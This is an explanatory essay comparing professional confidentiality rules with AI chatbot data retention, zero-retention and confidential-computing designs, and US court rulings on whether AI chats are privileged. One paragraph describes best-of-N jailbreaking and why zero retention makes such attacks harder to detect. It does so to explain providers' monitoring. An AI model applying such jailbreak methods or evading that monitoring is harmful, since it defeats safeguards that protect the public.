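HIPAA's covered entities include health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and many doctors and hospitals. The privacy rule also applies to business associates, which are outside companies that handle identifiable health information for a covered entity. An interpreting agency working for a hospital is usually a business associate. The hospital must have a contract that limits what the agency may do with patients' information and requires the agency to return or destroy it afterwards where feasible. Regulators can fine business associates directly. An interpreter on the hospital's staff falls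 under the hospital's own obligations. HIPAA places no duty on a patient's daughter who interprets, because she is neither staff nor a business associate. The doctor may still speak in front of her if the patient agrees.

Under the "minimum necessary" standard, covered entities and business associates must make reasonable efforts to limit what they use, share or request to what the purpose requires. A billing clerk may need to know that a patient had a blood test but not why the patient was worried. The standard does not apply when one doctor sends information to another for treatment. NCIHC's draft is stricter on this point, because interpreters may share what they learn only with members of the care team who need to know it.

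HIPAA also lets providers disclose patient information without consent for purposes such as treatment, payment and public health reporting, or in response to a court order. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, though state law may allow a claim and a medical board can discipline the doctor. State laws generally require doctors to keep medical records for years because later doctors may need them, and HIPAA doesn't require doctors to destroy them quickly.

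### *Jaffee v. Redmond* and the psychotherapist's privilege

Federal courts protect conversations with a psychotherapist much more strongly because of a case over a police shooting. In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, answered a report of a fight at an apartment complex and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She testified that he was about to stab someone, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed. After the shooting, Redmond had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. When Allen's family sued, their lawyers asked for Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The trial judge ordered both women to disclose the notes, and they refused. He then told the jurors that they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

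In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, an appeals court reversed the trial court's judgment and recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, but it let judges override the privilege when the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. The Supreme Court kept the privilege and rejected the balancing. A patient has to decide what to say before anyone knows whether there will be a lawsuit, and a privilege that depends on how a judge later weighs the evidence would not help her decide.

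Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness using an examination and test results, but a therapist depends on the patient talking frankly about memories and fears. He also thought that the privilege would keep little evidence from the courts, because without it patients would not make the damaging admissions that opposing lawyers hope to find. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege, and their promises of confidentiality would have meant little if federal courts ignored them. The Court included licensed social workers because many poorer people see them instead of psychiatrists.

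Justice Scalia dissented, asking how psychotherapy had thrived without the privilege if patients needed it so badly. He also pointed out that people benefit from confiding in their mothers, yet no privilege protects those conversations. H2O's *Excerpt from Jaffee v. Redmond*, part of an online casebook on evidence, notes that his dissent highlights questionable assumptions behind all privileges. Scalia had a point about the evidence, since the majority relied on professional opinion and agreement among the states rather than on measurements of how much patients hold back without that protection. Some chatbot users also confide despite doubting that their conversations are private, which suggests that some people will talk without a privilege. But Stevens's argument about predictability is still sound for patients who think about the risk.

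The Supreme Court of Canada took the approach that the US Supreme Court had rejected, holding in *M. (A.) v. Ryan* (1997) that judges should decide case by case whether therapy records are privileged. A woman was suing a psychiatrist for sexual assault, and he wanted the records of her later treatment by another psychiatrist. The court upheld an order that gave his lawyers and expert witnesses some of the records but did not let him see them himself. This approach lets judges limit disclosure instead of simply allowing or refusing it, but a patient can't be sure in advance which parts of her therapy a court will protect. English law has no general privilege for doctors or therapists, although a judge can take confidentiality into account before ordering disclosure.

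### Lawyers and the people who help them

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is much broader than attorney-client privilege. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, which most states follow in some form, it covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. Suppose a neighbour tells a lawyer that the client was drinking on the night of an accident. The lawyer must keep this confidential, but privilege does not cover it, because it did not come from a confidential communication between client and lawyer. If the client says the same thing while asking for legal advice, both protections apply. But privilege protects only the conversation, so the other side can still ask the neighbour or the client whether the client had been drinking.

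The duty also limits how lawyers may use what they learn. New York's rule, as the State Bar Association's opinion describes it, forbids lawyers to use confidential information to the client's disadvantage or for their own advantage. Exceptions in the model rule allow a lawyer to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, to answer a client's accusations, or to comply with a court order. The privilege has its own exceptions, the best known of which applies when a client seeks the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

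Lawyers rarely work alone, so courts have had to decide which of their helpers the privilege covers. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills, worked for a law firm in New York. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, wanted to know what Hopps had told Kovel about his finances. Kovel refused to answer. The government argued that nobody could have a privileged conversation with an accountant, and the trial judge agreed and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt. Kovel argued that everything clients told him was privileged because he worked for lawyers.

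Judge Henry Friendly rejected both arguments, starting with four ways a lawyer might communicate with a client who speaks a foreign language. The lawyer might send the client to an interpreter for a literal translation. The lawyer might know a little of the language and have a more fluent employee in the room, or the client might bring someone to do the same job. Or the lawyer might send the client to a non-lawyer who speaks the language, interviews the client for the lawyer and then gives his own summary, perhaps drawing on his own knowledge. Friendly saw no good reason to protect the first three conversations but not the fourth.

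Friendly then observed that accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. An accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's tax affairs does much the same work as an interpreter, so the privilege should cover what the client tells the accountant for that purpose. It does not apply when the client wants only accounting services or the accountant's own advice. It also does not cover what a client tells his own accountant before seeing a lawyer, even about the same problem. Friendly admitted that this line might look arbitrary, but he thought the privilege would otherwise extend to anyone on a law firm's payroll. The record did not show why Hopps had been talking to Kovel, so the court set aside the contempt judgment and sent the case back to find out.

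Courts have since read *Kovel* narrowly. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the film company Paramount was considering an investment that Goldman Sachs had proposed as a way to reduce Paramount's taxes. Paramount's tax lawyer spoke several times with David Ackert, a Goldman banker, to learn how the deal would work. When the tax authorities later wanted to question Ackert, Paramount claimed privilege. The Second Circuit assumed that the conversations had helped the lawyer advise his client but held that they were not privileged, because Ackert was supplying new information about the deal rather than helping the lawyer understand what Paramount had said.

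Later courts also became stricter about how necessary a helper must be. Friendly had extended the privilege to accountants by comparing them with interpreters, and wrote that an accountant's presence should be "necessary, or at least highly useful". McGuireWoods describes a dispute over an art purchase in which a law firm argued that its client's art agent had acted as an intermediary. The court accepted that she might have helped clarify some facts but found no privilege because she had not been indispensable. In a 2025 comment on a Delaware bankruptcy case, McGuireWoods concludes that the client's own helpers usually fall within the privilege only if they are translators or interpreters.

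The United Kingdom's Supreme Court was more restrictive in *Prudential* (2013). It refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants who advise on tax law, even though the same advice from a lawyer would have been covered, and left any change to Parliament. European Union law is also narrower than American law in its treatment of in-house lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations, because an employed lawyer is not independent enough.

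### Comparing the three professions

This is how the rules compare, mainly in the United States.

| | Interpreters | Doctors and therapists | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Members of professional bodies and court interpreters; usually not relatives who help out | Licensed professionals; under HIPAA, also covered entities and their business associates | Lawyers, who must also supervise their helpers |
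| What the duty covers | What they learn through the assignment | What they learn through care, including the medical record | All information relating to the representation |
| Who holds the privilege | The client or patient whose conversation they interpret | The patient, if the court recognises a privilege; federal courts do so for psychotherapy but not for general medicine | The client |
| Retention of records | Protect notes, then shred or erase them | Keep records for years, as state law requires | Keep client files, usually for years after a case ends |
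| Exceptions | Consent and legal orders; under many codes, abuse or serious harm | Consent, treatment, payment, public health, legal orders and serious threats | Consent, serious harm, self-defence and court orders; for privilege, crime or fraud |
| Sanctions | Reprimand or loss of certification; courts may stop appointing them | Loss of licence, lawsuits and HIPAA fines | Loss of licence and lawsuits |

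The professions differ most in how they treat records. Doctors and lawyers keep files because the patient or client will probably need them again. An interpreter's work is over when the conversation ends, so the interpreter seldom has a good reason to keep anything. In each case the purpose of the service determines how long the record should last.

That purpose also limits what the privilege covers. Hopps's conversations with Kovel could be privileged only if they helped him get legal advice, and a threat against a prosecutor is not privileged just because an interpreter hears it. All three professions recognise exceptions to confidentiality. Therapists, for example, may have a duty to warn someone a patient has threatened. A person has to judge whether the exception applies, and may have to answer for that judgement.

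In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins identifies four elements that recognised privileges share: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the recipient, a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the loss of evidence. Lawyers and therapists fit this description well. Interpreters are harder to fit, because the son-in-law in *Farahmand* apparently had no enforceable duty, yet the privilege survived. An enforceable duty therefore seems to be required of the professional, but not necessarily of everyone who helps.

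When helpers have no duty of confidentiality of their own, the professional has to impose one. New York lawyers must instruct and supervise the people who assist them, and hospitals must have contracts with their business associates. Since 2017, Germany's criminal code has allowed doctors and lawyers to share secrets with outside service providers, including IT companies, as far as the work requires. People who work for those providers can themselves go to prison for up to a year if they reveal what they learn. A professional who fails to bind them to secrecy can face the same penalty if a secret then gets out.

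## What do AI services keep, and can they be built to keep nothing?

Someone who uses a chatbot on her own phone has no doctor or lawyer to bind the provider to secrecy, so what happens to her words depends mostly on the provider's policies and how it has built its servers. If she types "I stopped taking my medication", her insurer or her ex-husband's lawyer might want that sentence, and whether there is a copy for them to request depends largely on which service she used.

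### In a consumer chatbot

In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the sentence stays in her account until she deletes it. It then disappears from her view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the November 2026 version of its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can keep it longer for security or legal reasons, as it had to in 2025 when a court ordered it to preserve deleted chats. If she also uploaded a photo of the pill bottle, ChatGPT may have saved the photo separately, and she would have to delete that too.

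Deletion also doesn't remove a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from her account. Someone might still recognise her from that chat. The sentence about medication could be anyone's, but the rest of the conversation might mention a rare diagnosis and the small town where she lives.

She could use a temporary chat instead, which does not appear in her history. OpenAI doesn't train its models on these chats while they remain temporary, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

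When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the July 2026 version of the company's *How long do you store my data?* If the user allows Anthropic to train on her chats, it may also keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs already started or models already trained.

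If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, regardless of the user's choices. A remark about medication shouldn't be a violation, but *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the criteria for such flags as opaque, so users can't easily tell what would trigger one.

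Mireshghallah and Li compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that all four trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. Anthropic was the last to adopt this policy, in September 2025. If a user who had opted out clicked the thumbs-up button under a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI could still train on the entire conversation. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had read a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

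Some of these details have already changed. Mireshghallah and Li reported that Anthropic kept conversations submitted as feedback for up to ten years, but the limit in the company's July 2026 policy is five. A user who read the terms when she signed up may be relying on rules that no longer apply.

Company staff can also read some conversations. According to its help pages as of 2025, OpenAI allowed authorised employees and contractors to look at chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Anthropic, according to its help pages, barred staff from reading consumer chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and for enforcing its usage policy.

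Whether conversations are used for advertising depends on the company. Anthropic says that Claude has no ads and that it does not sell users' data. When OpenAI announced ads for some ChatGPT plans in January 2026, it promised to keep conversations from advertisers and not to show ads near sensitive topics such as health. Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads in December 2025, though it said it would leave out health and several other sensitive subjects. Excluding sensitive topics depends on software recognising them, and it could miss a health disclosure in a conversation about travel. Someone planning a quiet weekend away after "a rough month off the tablets" has revealed much the same thing as the woman with the medication.

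In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They compared what data each company collects and how it uses that data, with a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The training data could include health information, biometric data and uploaded files. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in their training data.

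King and colleagues write "appear" because the policies often lacked essential information. Reading policies shows what companies permit themselves to do, but not what they actually do. Readers often couldn't tell, for example, whether a company filters out health details before training, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot.

### In a business account

Companies that pay for business accounts usually get better terms. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and under its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data.

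But the customer here is the organisation. If the woman types her sentence into a ChatGPT account that her employer provides, her employer may decide how long it is kept. OpenAI also gives enterprise customers a compliance interface that lets them retrieve files employees have saved. An employee who cares more about what her manager knows than about what OpenAI knows could be better off with a personal account, even though its terms are worse in most other respects.

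The sentence can also reach a business service without her knowing. Many apps send their users' messages to a larger company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a standard limit of 30 days for text sent this way, with exceptions for separate agreements, legal requirements and enforcement of its usage policy. The app's developer is not bound by that limit and may keep its own copy for as long as the app's terms allow.

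### Through a zero-retention interface

Zero data retention goes further, because the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers once it has processed them. The woman's message travels to the provider encrypted. A server decrypts it and holds it in memory while the model writes a reply. The server then sends the reply and frees the memory without writing the text to a database or log. The provider will usually still record which account made the request, when, and how much text it involved, in order to bill the customer.

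In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises eligible customers that its staff will not be able to review their content. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval and are responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. There are exceptions, including for image and file inputs in rare cases. An individual can't switch on zero data retention in an ordinary consumer account, so the woman would benefit only if the organisation behind her app had arranged it.

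A service that promises to keep nothing can't easily offer features that depend on stored information. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that text sent elsewhere for memory, external tools, account history or human safety review may remain accessible to the provider. Even without these features, the provider's server handles readable text for a few seconds, and the user has to trust that nobody has turned on logging.

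Zero retention also makes misuse harder to detect. A provider can check each message as it arrives, but some attacks are visible only across many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Any single version may look like a harmless request or a clumsy mistake.

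On 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. It began keeping prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements for its other models. Staff could not read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could see it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

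OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, offering zero retention on its frontier models and previewing Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen safeguards across interactions while keeping zero retention. Anthropic changed course two weeks later. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out a plan to keep the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that storage was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

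Anthropic's new arrangement protects a hospital or law firm from a leak at Anthropic, but it still creates a record. The woman's sentence would now be on the hospital's servers instead of the provider's. She may prefer this, because the hospital owes her a duty of confidentiality and the provider doesn't. But an opposing lawyer could ask the hospital for the record.

The table gives the main terms, with the date of each source. Providers change them often.

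| Service | Source and date | How long the provider keeps text | Training | Human review and exceptions to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | OpenAI, November 2026 | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Staff may review some chats; de-identified chats and security or legal needs are exceptions |
| Claude, consumer plans | Anthropic, July 2026 | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training | Depends on the user's setting | Staff may review some chats; 2 years for flagged chats, 7 for safety scores, 5 for feedback |
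| Gemini, consumer version | Mireshghallah and Li, October 2025 | 18 months by default | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| ChatGPT, business plans | OpenAI, June 2026 | Qualifying organisations set the period | No, by default | The organisation can retrieve saved files; security and legal needs are exceptions |
| Claude API | Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to 30 days | No, by default | Longer to enforce the usage policy or comply with the law |
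| OpenAI API with zero data retention | OpenAI, August 2026 | Not kept after processing | No, unless the customer opts in | No routine staff review; rare exceptions for images and files |
| Claude's Mythos-class models, for customers with zero retention elsewhere | Anthropic, June 2026; changed in September and November | 30 days at first; customers can now hold the data themselves | No, by default | Under the June rules, approved reviewers could see flagged text; flagged or legally required text could stay longer |

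### What HIPAA and the GDPR require

HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the consumer chatbot, because the provider is not the woman's doctor or insurer and isn't handling her information for either. It would cover the same sentence if her clinic offered the model through its patient portal, under a business associate contract. HIPAA also doesn't protect the copies of her records that she downloads from the clinic and uploads to a consumer chatbot herself.

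Other US laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it made the online counselling company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with Facebook and other advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. This power is of limited use when a company openly states in its policy that it trains on chats. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, also from 2023, covers health information that HIPAA does not. Under the act, a company needs a consumer's consent to collect more of this information than it needs to provide the service she requested.

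Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer chatbot the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. A company therefore needs more than the "legitimate interests" that businesses often rely on to process ordinary personal data. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so a training setting that is on by default would be a weak basis for using the woman's sentence.

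In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. This makes it less convincing for AI providers to argue that they never asked for health data and can't know in advance which messages will contain it. How far the ruling applies to AI training is still contested. In 2025 a German appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, although some of them would contain sensitive information. Training on private conversations seems harder to justify, because users have not published them.

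The GDPR also lets organisations keep data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require, but it sets no fixed period. Keeping a chat history until the user deletes it is fairly easy to justify if she wants to return to it. Training models is a separate purpose, so keeping the same text for years to do that needs its own justification.

Users can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or is legally required to keep it. Erasure is more difficult once a model has been trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If it isn't, deleting the original chat may not be enough to satisfy an erasure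 request.

### On the user's own device

The simplest way for the woman to keep the sentence from the provider is to download a model and run it on her own phone or laptop. The device's processor generates the reply, so the downloaded model works without an internet connection. The model's developer receives no text to keep, train on or use for advertising.

Even when the model runs locally, the device may still save the conversation, and a cloud backup may copy it to another company. Someone who obtains the device could read it. The FBI took Bradley Heppner's Claude documents from his home, so running the model locally would not have protected them. The app around the model can also send usage data to its developer unless the user checks or blocks it.

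A phone can run only a much smaller model than a data centre can, and a weaker model may give worse advice about stopping a drug. If the model tells the woman she can safely stop a drug that she should reduce gradually, the developer won't learn of the error unless she reports it. The developer also can't see whether people are using the model to plan crimes. In a conversation about medication, the woman may care more about the quality of the answer than about the small chance that someone reads the log.

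### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let people use a large model on a remote server without the server's owner being able to read their messages. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and memory that the rest of the machine can't read. Even an administrator with full control of the ordinary operating system should see only encrypted data there.

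The user still needs to know that the server has such an environment and what software is running inside it. Remote attestation lets the user check both in four steps.

1. As the server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the software produces a different one.
2. The chip signs the hash together with a new public encryption key, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
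3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the device encrypts the message with the public key. Only the software inside the protected environment can decrypt it.

The chip sends *H(c)*, the hash of the software *c*, and the public key *k*, with its signature over both. The device accepts them only if the signature is valid and *H(c)* is in *L*, the list of approved hashes. If a provider secretly added code to save users' messages, *H(c)* would change and the device would not send anything.

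Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version saved messages, it would still pass every check. Outside experts therefore have to be able to inspect the software. The list of approved versions also has to be public, so that a provider can't quietly approve a special version for one user.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute around these ideas and launched it in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones. In Apple's published design, the phone encrypts each request for particular servers and accepts only servers whose software appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not rewrite. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. Neither the relay nor Apple's routing equipment can read the request, which also makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's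 requests to a compromised server.

Apple's server deletes the request after answering. It has no remote login for engineers, and only types of log that Apple has specified in advance can leave it. Apple releases the software so that researchers can check these claims, and it has offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Meta has since announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, and Google has announced one called Private AI Compute.

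These systems let outsiders partly check the provider's promise, which ordinary zero retention does not. But in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the data centre's owner has, and the owner is one of the parties the technology is meant to keep out.

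Encryption also doesn't hide everything from someone watching the network. A month later, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which could often detect whether a chatbot conversation was about a chosen topic from the size and timing of its encrypted data packets. Someone monitoring the woman's connection might learn that she was asking about medication without being able to read her messages. Providers can disguise packet size and timing, and several did after the researchers warned them. A model running on her own device avoids this problem because it sends nothing.

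The International Center for Law & Economics argues that technical design may protect users sooner than a new legal privilege would, because a provider generally can't hand over what it can't access. This seems right for the provider's copy, but such a design doesn't protect the copy on the user's phone, and a company that adopted it voluntarily can later weaken it, including under government pressure.

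Confidential computing also leaves the provider with less data for investigating problems. The provider can run a safety check on each message inside the protected environment, but, as with zero retention, it struggles to detect an attack spread over hundreds of messages. Engineers can't look up a conversation to see why the model gave a bad answer. They can ask users to submit examples, but a user who got dangerous advice about her medication may not know it was dangerous.

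### What happens when someone needs the record

If the advice put her in hospital, she might want to sue the provider, and a transcript would be her best evidence. With zero retention, she would have one only if she or her app had saved it. Zero retention protects her from other people's demands for the record, but it may also protect the provider by leaving her without evidence.

Public bodies raise a similar problem. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that US agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they don't record their interactions with AI. Someone who loses a benefit after an official consulted a chatbot has good reason to want to know what the official asked, even if the official would rather keep it private.

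On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, for which the administration's new official term is "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, describes in detail the memorandum behind the guidance, by Attorney General Todd Blanche. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did when using AI, and of what the system did.

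Blanche says prosecutors should examine whether choices such as zero data retention were reasonable. They should ask whether zero retention made sense given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence. They can also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

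The memorandum does not ban zero retention. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Prosecutors can still give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. But they consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to bring charges, so a cautious company may keep more than it otherwise would. Robinson says it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat companies that limited retention because of privacy laws. American prosecutors could ask a company to explain why it deleted European customers' conversations, even if European regulators might have objected to its keeping them.

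Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) gave lawyers the opposite advice in August, arguing that any AI system handling client work should have zero data retention, to protect attorney-client privilege and competitive information. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because zero retention applies to the provider's copy, while the memorandum concerns the company's own records. A law firm can forbid its provider from storing anything and still keep what it needs in the client's file, where it already keeps other confidential material.

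How much a company needs to keep depends on what the AI did. Robinson's example is an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight, with no employee involved. If investigators look into the deal, the company's records may be the only account of what the agent did and why, so the company has little excuse for not keeping them. An AI that translates "I stopped taking my medication" for a doctor takes no action, and the doctor will write the fact in the patient's notes anyway. The hospital could record which version of the system it used and when, without keeping the patient's words. If the system had left out "stopped", the hospital would then have less evidence of the error, which is a reason to let the patient and doctor check an important translation before the system deletes it.

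## Are conversations with an AI privileged in court?

An opponent in a lawsuit may ask to read a chatbot conversation that survives on a server or laptop. In the United States, a person can usually resist by claiming attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, such as a list of questions for a witness. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts at least eight court opinions on AI and these protections in the roughly four months from February 2026. None of the opinions it describes found a chatbot conversation privileged, but several protected one as work product.

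### *United States v. Heppner*

When Bradley Heppner asked Claude about his defence, he already had lawyers, had received a grand jury subpoena, and knew that he was the target of the investigation. Prosecutors later accused him of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a public company, of more than $150 million. He used Claude to prepare reports on what the government might charge and how he might answer, and shared their contents with his lawyers, who had not asked him to do this. In November 2025 the FBI took documents from his home, about 31 of which recorded these exchanges, and prosecutors agreed not to read these until the judge ruled on his lawyers' objection.

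Judge Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, is confidential, and is made to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone defeated the claim. He wrote that comparing a chatbot to a word processor, as some commentators do, would not help Heppner, because using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged. Citing Robbins, he added that a privilege requires a trusting human relationship, which a user could not have with Claude.

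On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with a dispute, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. A client's private notes for a meeting with a lawyer might have been treated differently, but Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

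Rakoff found the third requirement, the purpose of the communication, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. Because they had not told him to do so, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and he noted that Claude disclaims giving it. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it recommended consulting a qualified attorney. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a fraud charge is probably looking for legal advice, even if the chatbot disclaims giving it.

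Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged either. Giving a lawyer a copy of an unprivileged document does not change its status.

A footnote in the opinion could affect many clients who have done nothing as unusual as Heppner. His lawyers had suggested in passing that the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff replied that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other outsider. On this reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot and asks what it means may lose the privilege over the letter's contents. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* notes that Rakoff didn't specify how far such a waiver extends. It could cover only what the client pasted, or also other advice on the same subject.

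The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. Federal courts in New York, following the Second Circuit, ask whether material was prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". His lawyers conceded that the documents later affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Rakoff viewed the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and he declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a plaintiff's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work.

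The judge left open what would have happened if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, the judge wrote, Claude "might arguably" have acted like a professional who helps a lawyer, as the accountant did in *Kovel*. But Anthropic's privacy policy would have been the same, and the judge did not explain why the documents would then have been confidential, so a lawyer who relies on this passage is taking a risk.

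Prosecutors had won access to the documents, but Rakoff suggested they could be problematic as trial evidence, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026).

### Work product for people without lawyers

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another person's AI materials. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Patti, 2026), Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing her former employer for discrimination. The judge refused the defendants' demand for everything about her use of AI tools in the case.

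The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares for litigation, so Warner could claim work-product protection without a lawyer. The defendants argued that she had waived it by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a party waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons". He also held that the defendants had filed their motion too late and that what they wanted was irrelevant or not worth the burden. Those reasons would have been enough to deny the motion, so his remarks about AI are less authoritative than later courts' reliance on them might suggest.

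Privilege and work-product protection have different waiver rules, which explains much of the apparent conflict with *Heppner*. If a client shows a friend a letter from her lawyer and her own notes for questioning a witness, she will usually lose the privilege over the letter because she has shared it with an outsider. The notes normally stay protected because her friend is not her opponent. Privilege protects a confidential relationship, while work-product protection stops one side from taking advantage of the other's preparation. *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery*, a memorandum to clients by Borden (2026), therefore concludes that typing something into a public chatbot can forfeit privilege but leave work-product protection intact.

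In Colorado, Archie Morgan was also suing a former employer, V2X, without a lawyer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti and gave two reasons why *Heppner* was different. Heppner's case was criminal, so the civil rule did not apply. He had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone who represents himself is both party and advocate.

She also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and that people don't give up all confidentiality by using Gmail. She drew on rulings that email and phone-location records can remain private even though a company holds them. Those rulings concern government searches, as she acknowledged, so they don't settle what counts as work product. She thought the argument for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because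 companies design many chatbots to invite candid disclosure.

Courts then applied this reasoning to other cases, sometimes cautiously. In *Tym v. Cerno*, the court adopted it "at this time and for this case only" and said work-product protection would cover the plaintiff's AI interactions if he had used AI to prepare his filings. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a self-represented defendant had used ChatGPT to draft his filings, and the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything in his account. He compared his use of ChatGPT to scribbling on a legal pad. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, quashed the subpoena. She found it reasonable for users to expect some confidentiality and compared chatbots to cloud storage.

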